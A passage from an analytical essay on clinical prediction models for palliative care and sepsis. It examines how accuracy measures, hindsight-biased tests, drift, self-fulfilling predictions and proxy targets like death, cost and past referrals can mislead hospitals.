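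A defender can reply that referrals also ration care, because they favour patients whose doctors have time to think about palliative care and are realistic about the prognosis. Compared with that system, reaching nine patients is better than reaching seven. This is a good reply, but a defender who makes it can no longer claim that nobody loses. The case for the model then depends on how many people in need it helps the team reach, which the hospital would have to measure. If only one of the five flagged patients had serious needs, the team would reach six instead of seven, and the model would have made things worse.

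A hospital could pay for extra places for flagged patients so that they don't take places from referred patients. If it doesn't, it should say openly that the model partly determines who waits.

### Labels and new uses

A flag can also affect a patient long after the visit. The model might, for example, flag a woman by mistake. She agrees to see the palliative-care doctor, who finds that she needs little. Three months later she arrives in the emergency department with pneumonia, and another doctor sees the old flag, which she had no chance to refuse, while deciding whether to put her on a ventilator. If he takes it to mean that she is dying anyway, a tool meant only to prompt a conversation could start the self-fulfilling prognosis that Beil and colleagues fear in intensive care.

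This could happen at Stanford, where all clinicians can now see the flag. The hospital could look for it by comparing patients just above and below the 0.25 threshold. Patients with predicted risks of 0.24 and 0.26 should be about equally ill, so a sudden drop in intensive-care admissions above the threshold would suggest that the flag had changed their treatment. The drop might also have a benign cause, since some flagged patients will have decided against intensive care after talking to a doctor. Researchers would have to check whether it also appeared among flagged patients whose wishes nobody had discussed with them.

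Hospitals can reduce the risk by showing the flag only to the palliative-care team and deleting it after a few weeks. The team can record its own findings in the chart, such as uncontrolled pain, which are more useful to the next doctor than a predicted risk of death.

People may also find new uses for a score. According to UnitedHealth, the same nH Predict estimates that help families prepare for discharge also help set the dates of reviews that can end coverage. At Stanford, a list that one doctor received by e-mail became a flag for every clinician, with a different model and a much lower threshold. Nothing suggests that the change at Stanford harmed anyone, but it shows how quickly the use of predictions can spread. A hospital short of beds could start using the score to decide which patients to admit to intensive care without any new software.

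As a safeguard, a hospital could specify in writing who may see the model's score and what they may do with it, forbid using it to refuse treatment, and require a new review before anyone uses it for another purpose. The wording matters. In the nH Predict case, the plaintiffs' two remaining claims depend on what UnitedHealth wrote in its insurance documents. But such promises may be slow to protect anyone. Nearly three years after the lawsuit began, the court has not decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promises, and many of the plaintiffs are estates. Patients might be even less able to enforce a hospital's internal policy, so someone at the hospital has to check that staff follow it.

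### Checking patients without flags

Clinicians find a model's false alarms because they read the charts of flagged patients, but nobody routinely reads the other charts to see whom the model missed. Beil and colleagues recommend continuous auditing to reduce the risk of discrimination, and other ways of checking a model's outputs when full explanation is impossible. Checks on a triage model should include reading a random sample of charts from patients it did not flag.

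Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients in a month and the model flags 50. The palliative-care team reads 100 charts chosen at random from the other 950 and finds eight patients who should have had a visit. That suggests the model missed about 76 patients, although with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be from about 40 to 140. The team could then check how many of the eight saw a palliative-care doctor anyway through an ordinary referral. If few did, ordinary referrals aren't reaching the patients the model misses.

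A random sample of 100 may include only a few people who had most of their earlier treatment elsewhere, like the woman whose sparse record gave her a low score. The team should read extra charts from groups it suspects the model overlooks, and report each group's results separately. This takes some of the time the model was supposed to save, but the team would only have to do it a few times a year.

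## How predictive accuracy is measured and where it misleads

London holds that a hospital can rely on a model nobody understands if careful tests have shown that it is accurate. How much this permits depends on the tests. Most of them use old records, and researchers must decide which patients to include, when to make each prediction and what to count as a correct one. These decisions can make a model look more accurate than it will be on the ward. Other faults appear only after release, because the patients change or because doctors act on the predictions in ways that change the outcomes.

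### From percentages to patients

About 11% of the admitted patients in the Stanford study died 3 to 12 months later. At that rate, 110 of 1,000 inpatients would die in that window. With a sensitivity of 0.32 and a precision of 0.9, the network would flag about 39 patients, of whom 35 would die in the window and 4 would not. It would miss the other 75 deaths. A patient without a flag would still have a nearly 8% risk of dying in the window, compared with 11% before scoring.

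Precision also depends on how common the outcome is. At a hospital where only 50 of 1,000 inpatients die in the window, the same network, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, would produce 16 correct flags and about 4 wrong ones. Its precision would drop to just under 80%.

The Pennsylvania cancer tool flags patients far more readily, at a predicted risk of 10% or more. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, report that 795 of 2,261 flagged patients died (35%), compared with 622 of 18,245 unflagged patients (3.4%). For every 1,000 patients, the tool flagged 110, of whom 39 died, while 30 of the other 890 died. The tool therefore flagged 56% of the patients who died, but about two in three flagged patients were still alive at the end of follow-up.

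These percentages only approximate the tool's precision and sensitivity, because the tool predicts death within 180 days, whereas Manz and colleagues counted deaths up to the end of the trial's follow-up. A patient who joined early could have died after day 180 and still been counted, and one who joined late may have been followed for less than 180 days. The figures also can't show whether Pennsylvania's model is better or worse than Stanford's, because Pennsylvania's scored cancer outpatients and Stanford's scored hospital patients of every kind.

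### Choosing a threshold

Where to set the threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose that finding a patient who will die in the window is worth B, and that reading the chart of someone who won't costs C. For a patient whose risk is p, reading the chart brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. The two are equal when

C / B = p / (1 − p)

A team willing to read up to nine charts unnecessarily to find one dying patient treats the harm of an unnecessary review as one-ninth of the benefit of finding that patient, so it should act on any predicted risk above 10%. A team willing to read only one chart unnecessarily for each dying patient it finds should act on risks above 50%.

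Vickers and Elkin used this relation in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) to define a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the risk at which the team thinks action becomes worthwhile. The formula subtracts the false alarms, weighted by the harm each one does, from the correct flags. The table applies it to the 1,000 Stanford inpatients and gives results per 1,000 patients. The figures for the lower cut-off are invented.

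| Who gets a flag | Flagged | Die in the window | Net benefit if t = 10% | Net benefit if t = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's cut-off | 39 | 35 | 34.6 | 31 |
| A lower cut-off | 120 | 66 | 60 | 12 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 110 | 11.1 | −780 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the same network and the same AUROC, a team that tolerates nine unnecessary charts does better with the lower cut-off, while a team that tolerates only one does better with Stanford's. The Pennsylvania results give a net benefit of about 31 per 1,000 at a threshold of 10%. Flagging every patient there would give about −34, which is worse than having no tool.

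If a model is well calibrated, a team gets the highest net benefit by setting the cut-off at its own value of t. If the model reports half of each patient's true risk, a cut-off of 10% selects only patients whose true risk is at least 20%. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, concludes that decision-based measures add practical insight to measures of ranking and calibration.

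Net benefit doesn't account for how many patients a team can see. A team with time for 40 patients a month can't act on 120 flags, however high the net benefit, and will have to start with the highest scores. The calculation can still help the hospital decide whether to hire, since moving from 39 flags to 120 would mean reviewing 81 more charts and finding 31 more patients. But the formula also counts every correctly predicted death as a success, whether or not the patient needed palliative care or benefited from the visit.

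### Tests that pick the date with hindsight

Stanford's team tested their model on old records and used their knowledge of who had died to choose the date of each prediction. For a patient who had died, they took the earliest suitable visit between 12 and 3 months before the death. For a patient with no recorded death, they took the latest suitable visit with at least 12 months of records after it. In both groups they preferred hospital admissions to other visits. Harman has to take patients on the day they arrive, before anyone knows how long they will live.

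The rules excluded patients who died within three months of the prediction and patients who died shortly after the twelve months ended, though any ward contains both. The latter were missing because the comparison group included only people with no recorded death. A woman with heart failure who will die in month 15 is hard for a model to distinguish from one who will die in month 11, because the two look much alike. The test could not count the first woman as a survivor; it could include her only by using a later prediction date, from which she would count as a death. Leaving out such borderline patients probably raised the network's AUROC.

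Leaving out the early deaths affects precision. Suppose another 40 patients on the ward will die within three months, and the network flags 25 of them. The list grows from 39 names to 64. Only 35 of the 64 die in the window, so precision falls from 90% to 55%, even though 60 die within a year. Harman might not regard those 25 flags as mistakes, but the published figure doesn't apply to the list she would get.

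One of Stanford's rules made the test harder by using the earliest suitable visit of each patient who died. This moved the prediction back towards 12 months before death, when the signs of decline are weaker. The published figures are still probably too favourable, but nobody can say by how much without repeating the test.

Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, measured how much hindsight can mislead in predicting childbirth, where the timing is well understood. They selected 30,000 women who gave birth and 30,000 who did not from a year of American insurance claims, matched by age and postcode. They trained some models on one month of each woman's records, from three months before the birth or a matching date. These models did well on test records chosen the same way, because every woman who was going to give birth was about six months pregnant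 in that month.

The researchers then had the same models predict from each woman's January records whether she would give birth by the end of the year, and the models did far worse. A woman who gave birth in November had not yet conceived in January, so her records showed no sign of pregnancy, and the models predicted with high confidence that women like her would not give birth. Models trained on January records from the start did moderately well, about as well as anyone could with so little information.

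A neural network performed better than logistic regression on the flawed test but worse on the realistic one. An opaque model's advantage in accuracy may therefore disappear or even reverse in use if the evidence for it comes from records that researchers sampled by outcome. Yuan and colleagues add that a better algorithm cannot fix this, because the fault lies in the data the models receive.

Childbirth is an extreme case, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, and Stanford's rules were milder because they allowed dates anywhere in a nine-month period before death. But the same fix works for both and is easy to apply. The Stanford team could take everyone who was in hospital on certain dates in a past year, score them with the data available that morning, and follow all of them for 12 months, including those who died early. Yuan and colleagues also suggest picking dates at random or using several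 dates for each patient.

### Epic's sepsis models

An external validation tests a model on patients from outside the group its developers used. Many models do worse on this test, and the best-known example is Epic's model for predicting sepsis. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUROC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In every 1,000 stays, about 70 patients developed sepsis. The model raised an alert in about 180 stays, including roughly 23 of the 70 with sepsis, and missed the other 47.

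Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis and dated its onset. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, because such alerts give the clinician little new information. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

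The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could mean that a doctor had already recognised the infection and started treating it. The model was a logistic regression, so anyone with access to its formula could have found the antibiotic term quickly.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses boosted trees and which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients, and was higher at every site. A defender of opaque models can fairly cite this result, but Epic changed much more than the type of model, so the improvement can't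 be attributed to the trees alone.

The results from the four sites also show why one hospital can't copy another's cut-off. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's cut-off. The model did best where most sepsis began in the emergency department, and less well at the two specialist centres, whose patients were more complex. The researchers also had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because those patients met the definition within an hour of arrival and had no blood count, which the model needs for a reliable early score.

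Precision depended heavily on what the researchers counted as a prediction. The program calculates a new score every 15 minutes. When they counted each stay once, 13 to 26% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. When they counted every score above the cut-off and checked for sepsis within the next four hours, precision was only 2 to 4%. The first figure is useful to a hospital that wants a daily watch list, but the second is closer to what a nurse who has to respond to every alert would see. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) points out that many studies evaluate sepsis models patient by patient, so their results may not show how often a single alert is right.

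### Drift

A model that has passed a local test can still get worse later, which researchers call drift. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, compare drift to an unprinted expiry date. It happens as populations age, new treatments arrive, and hospitals change how they measure and record things.

The Covid-19 pandemic brought many such changes at once. Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first Covid patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the model may have become less accurate with a new mix of patients, or that the alerts may have been accurate but too numerous for overstretched staff. Retraining the model would help only with the first problem.

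A mortality model used in cancer care had a similar problem. Clinicians used it to choose patients for early conversations about their care. Parikh and colleagues reported in 2023 that the model identified markedly fewer high-risk patients during the pandemic, although its overall ability to rank patients by risk hardly changed. The drop may have been partly because patients were having fewer laboratory tests.

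*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes the same pattern in models that predict death in hospital after surgery. The balance between precision and sensitivity got drastically worse, while the AUROC of some of the models barely moved. The data come from a single hospital with few patients in the first wave, but the arithmetic applies to any rare outcome. If 10 of 1,000 surgical patients die and a model flags 8 of them, along with 20 survivors, its precision is 29%. If it later flags 60 survivors instead of 20, precision falls to 12%. The AUROC changes little because it depends on the share of survivors flagged, which has only risen from 2% to 6%. A hospital that monitors only the AUROC could therefore miss the increase in false alarms, which its nurses would notice first.

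Slow changes can matter as much as sudden ones. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a model for American veterans, measured drift separately in the years before the pandemic and during its first phase. Without this kind of comparison, a hospital might blame the pandemic for a decline that had started years earlier.

### Predictions that make themselves true

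So far the patients' outcomes have been independent of the model, but once doctors act on its predictions, the outcomes depend partly on the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients and look more accurate because of that harm.

One example is palliative radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare some of them the side effects, so it treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model bases its predictions on tumour growth rate, because patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the people who would gain most from it.

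Invented numbers can illustrate what happens to the accuracy figures. The hospital has 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and before it adopts the model, it treats them all.

| | Alive at six months, all treated | Alive at six months, model in use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 (no longer treated) |
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 (still treated) |
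| Model's AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more people die, and the AUROC rises by a tenth because the two groups now differ more, which makes survivors easier to tell from non-survivors. Someone who looked only at the AUROC would consider this a success. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the AUROC of harmful models could rise this much without extreme assumptions about the treatment.

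A calibration check would have revealed the problem, because the model had predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients lived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model used to guide treatment is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment made no difference. A hospital should therefore expect a useful model to lose calibration, and should find out why. If it simply retrains the model on the new records, the model will predict 20% survival and appear well calibrated again, and the figures will no longer show the harm.

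When clinicians act on a model's warnings and prevent the predicted outcomes, its measured accuracy falls. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh discuss this problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019). Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Of those flagged, 40 would die without extra treatment, and 45 of the other 900 die. If doctors treat the flagged patients and save half of the 40, precision falls from 40% to 20% and the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.61. A hospital that judged the model by accuracy might switch it off, even though it had helped to save 20 lives.

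The same change in AUROC can reflect benefit or harm, depending on how doctors treated patients before the model was introduced. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show this for a simple case, where the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. A rising AUROC means harm if the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a good prognosis, while a falling AUROC means benefit if it used to treat no one and now treats those at high risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues don't recommend their scheme for evaluating new models, and real hospitals are more complicated than this case.

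Predictions used for palliative outreach can also affect the outcome they are scored against, even though a visit is not meant to change whether the patient dies within the year. If a model flagged a woman by mistake, and her doctor then hesitated to put her on a ventilator and she died, the prediction would count as correct. A few such cases would make the model's precision look better.

Clinicians can also affect how researchers label the outcome, even when they don't affect the patient. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert that led a doctor to order both could help a doubtful case count as sepsis. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility, but note that sepsis was no more common after the new model arrived than before. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive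 Decision Support Tools*, treat such responses as a general obstacle to checking models already in use, and look to causal inference for a solution.

Comparing patients before and after a hospital adopts a model is a weak test, because other things change in the meantime. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compares outcomes for all their patients with outcomes for the other clinicians' patients. London asks for something similar, so a hospital that followed his advice in full would avoid most of the errors described here, unlike one that relied on a published AUROC.

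### What reading the model would reveal

Some of these faults are visible in the model itself, most clearly the antibiotic term in Epic's first version. A cancer specialist who read the radiotherapy model would see that fast tumour growth lowers predicted survival. If she already knew that fast-growing tumours respond well to radiotherapy, she might object to using the model to withhold treatment, as the Pittsburgh team objected to the asthma rule. To learn how many patients the policy had harmed, the hospital would still need to compare outcomes with and without treatment.

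Reading a model is less help with drift. If a model had a term for the number of recent blood tests, a reader could predict that it would become less accurate if doctors ordered fewer, but only new records could show that they had. Reading would probably not have revealed the flaw in the childbirth models either. Yuan and colleagues' logistic regression failed on the January records along with their neural network, and a doctor who read the regression's weights would presumably have found a sensible link between antenatal care and giving birth. To find the flaw, she would have needed a description of how the researchers chose the dates. A reader also can't determine the right threshold from a model's weights.

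People who want to use only readable models therefore need the same tests as everyone else. Their advantage is that when a test shows something odd, they can look for the term in the model that caused it.

Outsiders can check a study's design only if the developers describe it. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline, lists what researchers should report about a prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. The list includes the source of the data, the rules for including patients, the definition and timing of the outcome, and the treatment of missing values. The 2026 sepsis study followed this guideline. PROBAST+AI, from 2025, is a tool for judging studies. It has separate questions for the development of a model and for its evaluation, and covers the patients and data, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. A reviewer who applied it to the Stanford network would have reason to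 question the choice of prediction dates.

These standards can't compel a hospital to re-evaluate a model it has already installed. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, recommends learning TRIPOD+AI and its sister guidelines for trials, but observes that most AI tools in clinical use are never systematically re-evaluated. Hospitals rarely have money for re-evaluation, and regulators rarely require it.

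## Whether death, cost or past referrals can stand in for need

TRIPOD+AI asks developers to define the outcome that their model predicts, but a clearly defined outcome can still be the wrong one. Stanford's model, for example, predicts death, although Harman wants to find patients with unmet palliative needs. Death is a proxy target, a recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict in place of what they care about. Other developers have used the cost of care or past referrals. A model can predict any of these accurately and still direct help to the wrong patients.

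### What accuracy on a proxy leaves out

Suppose every patient either has an unmet palliative need or does not. The ideal score would be P(need | record), the probability of need given everything in the patient's record. But a model learns from whatever outcome its developers supply, so with enough data its score approaches P(proxy | record). The difference between a patient's score and the probability of need therefore has two parts:

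score − P(need | record) = prediction error + proxy gap

prediction error = score − P(proxy | record)

proxy gap = P(proxy | record) − P(need | record)

AUROC, precision and calibration all compare scores with the recorded proxy, so they measure only prediction error. More data or a better algorithm can reduce that error, but the gap between the proxy and need would stay the same even if the model predicted the proxy perfectly. The asthma rule came from a similar gap, between the risk of death in hospital and the risk at home.

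A patient's risk of death can differ from their need for palliative care and still rank patients correctly. If every patient were twice as likely to need palliative care as to die within the year, a list in order of risk would also be in order of need. The harm comes when the relationship between risk and need varies between patients. Imagine 100 people with cancer and 100 with lung disease, all with a predicted risk of 30%. In each group 30 die within the year, so the predictions are calibrated for both. But the cancer clinic already manages symptoms well, and only 20 of its patients have unmet needs, compared with 60 of the lung patients. A team that goes by the scores will treat the two groups as equally urgent. Comparing the scores with deaths can't reveal the mistake, because the scores predict deaths accurately.

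### Death

A woman having a bone-marrow transplant may be in severe pain even though her doctors expect to cure her. Palliative care could help her, as Avati and colleagues acknowledge, but a good mortality model will give her a low score. It will also give low scores to people with painful chronic illnesses and decades to live. The model's AUROC increases when it ranks all of these patients below those who are about to die.

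Other patients die without having needed the team. A man with heart disease may feel well until his heart suddenly stops. Another patient may be dying slowly of cancer, but her oncologist has already controlled her pain and discussed her wishes. Flagging either patient would count as a correct prediction. The man might still have wanted to talk about resuscitation, so whether he had a need depends partly on what the service offers. Wilson, Philpot and colleagues (2021), in *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling*, call death a "substandard" proxy because many people at risk of dying don't need palliative care and many people at low risk would benefit from it.

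Death has one advantage over cost and past referrals as a stand-in for need because it is less likely to reflect doctors' habits. Doctors decide whom to refer and how much to spend, but they have less direct control over who dies.

Avati and colleagues tested whether predicted death could stand in for palliative-care need. They drew 50 patients at random from those the network flagged at 90% precision, and the palliative-care team read their charts. The team judged all 50 suitable for referral on the prediction date, including any who went on to live for more than a year. The researchers also found that many high-scoring patients who survived had a terminal diagnosis or used health services heavily, so some patients whose deaths the network wrongly predicted did need palliative care.

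This is encouraging, but 50 charts is a small sample. If 6% of the flagged patients were unsuitable, a random sample of 50 would include no unsuitable patients about one time in 20. Avati and colleagues also report no comparison group of unflagged patients. The network flags about 39 of every 1,000 inpatients. If the team had judged just 10% of the other 961 suitable, the network would have found 39 suitable patients and missed 96. Avati and colleagues also don't mention mixing in other patients' charts, so the reviewers may have known that every chart came from a flagged patient, which could have made them more lenient. The result also comes from the old network at a strict threshold. Stanford's current tree model flags 38% of hospital-medicine patients, and a review of its flags might give a very different result.

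A survey at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston did include patients the prediction tool had not flagged. *Looking Beyond Mortality Prediction* describes the tool, which was made of eight machine-learning models and counted a patient as high risk if any of them put the chance of death within a year at 50% or more. The researchers invited all 66 primary-care doctors at four clinics, and 20 took part. Each doctor said whether a serious illness conversation was needed for up to 20 of their own patients. About half of these patients were high risk, but the doctors did not know which. The patients had conditions such as heart failure, lung disease or dementia, or belonged to a care-management programme. The researchers left out people with cancer, who usually attend a separate centre.

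The doctors received 312 names. Eight of those patients had died and the doctors did not recognise another 20, which left 284:

| | Doctor: conversation needed | Doctor: not needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: high risk | 123 | 22 | 145 |
| Tool: low risk | 56 | 83 | 139 |
| Total | 179 | 105 | 284 |

Doctors agreed that 123 of the 145 patients the tool flagged (85%) needed a conversation, but they thought 56 of the 139 patients it did not flag (40%) needed one too. The tool therefore flagged 68.7% of the patients who needed a conversation in their doctor's view, and gave a low risk to 79.1% of those who did not.

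In ordinary use the tool would probably miss a much larger share of the patients in need, because the researchers deliberately chose similar numbers of high-risk and low-risk patients, and most clinics have far more low-risk ones. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 such patients and the tool flags 100. At the survey's rates, about 85 of the flagged patients and 363 of the others would need a conversation, so the tool would find only 19% of the patients in need. This assumes that the low-risk patients in the survey were typical of their group.

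The doctors' comments on the 22 flags they rejected show how risk can differ from need. They described 14 of the patients as stable or fairly robust, and two already had palliative care. For one, the doctor thought the conversation would be too emotionally difficult. Among the 123 patients on whom doctor and tool agreed, the doctors thought 117 would benefit from advance care planning but only 35 needed a palliative-care specialist. A score that works tolerably well for prompting a family doctor to start a conversation may therefore be a poor way to choose patients for a specialist.

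The doctors' opinions are also an imperfect measure of need. Fewer than a third of the doctors invited took part, and those who did decided for themselves what made a conversation necessary. Any kind of suffering that doctors overlook would also be missing from the survey. The survey is still better evidence of whom a mortality model misses than the 50 charts are.

### Cost

The best-known study of a proxy concerns a different scarce service. American hospitals and insurers give some patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, and many used a commercial algorithm to choose who received it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified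 as Black and 43,539 who identified as white.

The program calculated each patient's score from a year of insurance claims and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for the extra help, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues counted the chronic illnesses of Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure readings and worse laboratory results for diabetes, kidney failure, anaemia and cholesterol than white patients with the same score.

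The gap arose because the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to unequal access to care and to differences in how doctors treat Black and white patients. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. It gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients because it correctly predicted that the health system would spend less on them.

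To measure the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the cut-off were equally ill in both groups. This raised the proportion of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained new models with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the 3% of patients with the highest scores when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The program's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since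 a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the record. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the true gap was larger than the study found.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias using the program's scores, an independent measure of health, and each patient's race, without reading the program's weights. They could explain the bias because they knew the target was cost. Reading the weights might not have helped much, because a reader would have found no term for race and, presumably, many sensible terms for illnesses. A fully readable model with the same target would have favoured the same patients. This weakens the claim that only interpretable models can be safe, but it doesn't justify companies keeping their models secret, because a hospital that can't learn a model's target, or link its scores to patients' health, can't repeat the study.

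Death and cost are only weakly related, although some people hope to use predictions of death to reduce spending on futile treatment. *Improving palliative care with machine learning and routine data* (Storick, O'Herlihy and colleagues, 2019) reviews a study by Einav and colleagues of 5.6 million older Americans on Medicare, in which a model predicted death within a year with an AUROC of 0.87. The 1% of people at highest predicted risk accounted for less than 5% of spending, and nearly half of them survived the year. When Einav and colleagues gave the model partial information about who had actually died, its AUROC rose to 0.96, but it became no better at identifying high spending.

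Cost can also influence a triage programme after developers have chosen the model's target. Fierce Healthcare reports that Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, ran a pilot in which AI helped identify candidates for palliative or hospice referral. A pre-launch analysis estimated that raising one hospital's hospice referral rate from 3.7% to 4.2% would mean 15 more referrals a year and a possible saving of $411,825. Hospice might well have been right for those 15 patients, but if the hospital judged the programme by savings, its staff would have a reason to favour referrals that cut spending over visits to patients whose pain is expensive to treat.

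### Past referrals

A model that predicts which patients doctors will refer might seem to avoid the faults of using death or cost as a measure of need. Doctors refer people in pain who have years to live, and they know about family conflicts and fears that no billing code records.

Mayo Clinic in Minnesota took this approach for its inpatients. *Improving the delivery of palliative care through predictive modeling and healthcare informatics* (Murphree, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained on 68,349 hospital stays from 2017 "to predict the need for PC consult" (PC is palliative care). Hospital records show which consultations doctors requested, not which patients needed one, so the model almost certainly learned to predict requests. Mayo's protocol for a similar model in primary care, *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care*, states that the target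 was the presence of a palliative-care consultation.

Other researchers move just as easily between use of care and need for it. In *Exploratory Study of Palliative Care Utilization and Medical Expense for Inpatients*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2022) explored a model of which Taiwanese inpatients use palliative care at the end of life, and hoped it would help staff focus on those who may require it.

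If doctors refer only patients who need palliative care, then

P(referral | record) = P(need | record) × P(referral | need, record)

The last term is the chance that a patient in need gets a referral. If it is the same for everyone, the ranking is sound. Suppose every doctor misses half of the patients in need, only for lack of time. The patients they miss resemble the ones they refer, so the model gives both groups high scores. This is an advantage of training on referrals, because the team can then find the patients whom doctors missed.

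Past referrals are a poor stand-in for need when doctors miss some kinds of patient more than others. For example, a cancer unit and a heart unit might each have 100 patients, 40 of whom need palliative care. The cancer doctors refer 30 of their 40 and the heart doctors refer 10. A model trained on these referrals, with the unit as an input, will predict a 30% chance of referral for cancer patients and 10% for heart patients. Following its predictions will send the palliative-care team mostly to the cancer unit, where 10 patients in need remain unreferred, compared with 30 in the heart unit. The predictions will be perfectly calibrated for referral, and a test against new referrals will confirm them as long as the doctors keep referring patients at the same rates.

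The most influential inputs in Mayo's model were previous palliative care, the hospital unit, albumin and troponin (both blood tests), and metastatic cancer. Albumin and cancer plausibly reflect illness. The hospital unit could reflect either how ill its patients are or how readily its doctors refer them, and the model cannot separate the two. To plan a trial of the model, Wilson and colleagues used the 2017 admissions to simulate what would happen on 12 nursing units. Without the model, the share of patients who got a consultation ranged from 9.2% on one unit to 20.8% on another. Some of that difference surely came from illness, but referral habits may account for the rest.

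Previous palliative care strongly predicts a future consultation but is only a weak sign of a need that everybody has overlooked. Mayo reduced this problem by excluding patients whom the palliative team had already seen during the same stay or was currently following. A specialist also reviewed the list before anyone contacted the patients' doctors, which protects against unnecessary referrals but doesn't help patients missing from the list.

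Murphree and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 in testing and 0.91 once the model was running in the hospital, so it predicts consultations well. But its AUROC would be just as high if it missed the same patients that doctors overlook, and a model that found many of these patients might score lower because they would count as false alarms.

The problem may be worse where referrals are rare. Mayo's primary-care records covered 116,108 patients and only 571 consultations. If just 2% of those patients had palliative needs, at least three-quarters of the people in need appeared in the data as examples of people who did not get a consultation, and the model learned to treat them accordingly. It still had a concordance of 0.96 in cross-validation. (Concordance is similar to AUROC, but takes account of when each consultation happened.)

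Retraining can reinforce the pattern if the new data include consultations that the model prompted. Those patients are recorded as ones whom doctors referred, so the next version learns partly from the previous version's rankings. The hospital could avoid this by marking which consultations the model prompted and having the team review some patients whom the model ranked low.

Healthcare Innovation's *Mayo Clinic, Bayesian Health Develop Solution to Expand Palliative Care Access* (2026) describes a newer tool meant to help hospital teams spot unmet needs earlier. A hospital considering any such tool should ask the developer which recorded event was used to represent an unmet need during training, and the developer can answer in a sentence even if the model is opaque.

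### Fairness audits and the outcome they use

Hospitals increasingly check whether a model works equally well for different groups, but palliative care researchers rarely do. Zaidi and colleagues found that 8 of 121 studies fully examined equity in their model's performance, 8 did so in part, and 105 did not address it.

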